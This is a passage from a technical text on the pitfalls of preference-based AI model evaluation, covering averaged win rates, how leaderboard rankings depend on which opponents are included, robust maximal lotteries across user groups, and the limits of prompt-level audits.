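Developers often report the share of comparisons that a new model wins against an old one, averaged over prompts. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer the new model's answer on four prompts in ten, and 45 per cent prefer it on the other six. The average win rate is

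0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 45 = 63 per cent,

yet the new model loses the majority on most prompts. Another model that won 55 per cent of the votes on every prompt would have a lower average and never lose a majority.

An average win rate w above one half guarantees only that the model wins the majority on at least a share 2w − 1 of the prompts. The worst case is a model that wins every vote on some prompts and just under half on the rest. A win rate of 63 per cent guarantees a majority on only 26 per cent of prompts, and 90 per cent guarantees it on 80 per cent. To find the actual share, the developer needs several votes on each prompt.

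A policy can also win a majority of comparisons while earning a lower average reward. *AnyRank* (2026) gives an example with three policies. The first earns a reward of 1 on 30 per cent of attempts and 0 otherwise, the second earns 1 on 70 per cent of attempts and 0 otherwise, and the third always earns 0.85. The second beats the third in 70 per cent of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry ranking puts it first however much data is collected, even though its average reward is 0.7. *AnyRank* treats this as an error, which it is if the goal is average reward, but it is correct as a majority ranking.

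### Leaderboards depend on the list of opponents

Public leaderboards such as LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, fit Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes between models. Like a reward model's scores, these depend on which alternatives are included, so a model gains on its rivals when the leaderboard adds opponents that it beats more heavily than they do.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took about 100,000 votes covering 55 models, removed one family of models at a time, refitted the scores, and compared the order of the remaining models before and after. Including a family could move another model by one to four places. Including Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone raised six models by one to three places. Removing a family also removes many votes, so they repeated the test with the same number of votes removed at random. Random removal explained some of the movement, but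 for 38 per cent of models, adding or removing a single other model had a larger effect than random removal could produce.

The mix of pairs matters too, as it does for a reward model. Leaderboards often show users some pairs more than others, for example to separate two models with similar scores. To correct for this, Sargent and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair, so that every pair counts equally. The ranking still depends on which models are on the list.

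Confidence intervals do not cover this dependence. Chatbot Arena accounts for overlapping intervals in its ranks, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), but the intervals describe the uncertainty from a limited number of votes. That uncertainty alone can be large. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have had any rank from 1 to 29.

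### Evaluating models with robust maximal lotteries

In February 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposed replacing the single ranking with a probability distribution over models. An ordinary maximal lottery uses pooled votes, which can hide disagreement between groups of users. The robust version chooses the distribution p with the largest value of

min over M, min over q, Σ p(i) · q(j) · M(i, j),

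where M(i, j) is the margin of model i over model j and q is the opponent's distribution. The tables M cover every permitted weighting of the user groups. A setting ρ limits how much weight can move between groups. At ρ = 0 the result is the ordinary lottery, and at ρ = 1 it protects against the worst result in any single group.

Suppose 70 per cent of votes come from English prompts. Model A wins 70 per cent of votes against model B on those prompts and 40 per cent on other prompts. A wins 61 per cent of the pooled votes, so the ordinary lottery always picks A. At ρ = 1 the robust lottery picks A two thirds of the time and B one third. Its worst result is 43 per cent of the votes, compared with 40 per cent for always picking A. No lottery can guarantee more than 50 per cent, because the opponent can use the same lottery.

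The researchers tested the method on 37,109 LMArena votes between 23 models, grouped by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided it among that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back from the calculation, increasing ρ raised the win rate in the worst-served group and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. The gap between the win rates on the votes used in the calculation and those held back fell from about 6 percentage points to 2. The worst-served group also gained on HUMAINE, a dataset in which the researchers grouped annotators by ethnicity.

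They also report that on the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups drawn at random preferred different models 42 to 47 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of real disagreement. The 23 models form 253 pairs, with only about ten Chinese votes per pair, and the most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, had five. Because these five pairs are the most extreme of the 253, some of the reversals are probably due to chance. The results on held-back votes are better evidence for the method.

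Robust lotteries address disagreement between groups, but they still pool all the prompts within each group. A model can therefore win the pooled vote in every language and lose the majority vote on most prompts, as the 63 per cent example shows. The method helps a developer choose between models, but the developer must still audit individual prompts to find out whether a model gives majority-preferred answers.

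### What the audit cannot show

An untested answer might beat the winner. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) offers a weaker target, a candidate that loses by majority to less than a small share ε of the candidates drawn from some distribution. A developer can test for this by drawing new answers from the model. If the winner beats or ties with all of 60 new answers, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the model's answers would beat it. At 200 votes per answer, this test takes 12,000 labels for one prompt, and it cannot rule out better answers that the model rarely writes.

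The result also applies only to the population that the voters represent. Suppose the 200 voters represent 80 per cent of the model's users, and the missing 20 per cent prefer note to talk by nine to one. Talk's share among all users is then 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent, which is not a majority. Collecting more votes from the same population would narrow the confidence interval but would not reveal this, because the same people would still be left out.

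Preferences can change with wording. Talk's 60 per cent could be an average of 70 per cent for two wordings and 40 per cent for a third that sounds confrontational. The vote could also change if the user added that the neighbour had shouted at them last week. Testing several wordings of both the prompt and the answers shows how widely the result holds, but each combination needs enough votes.
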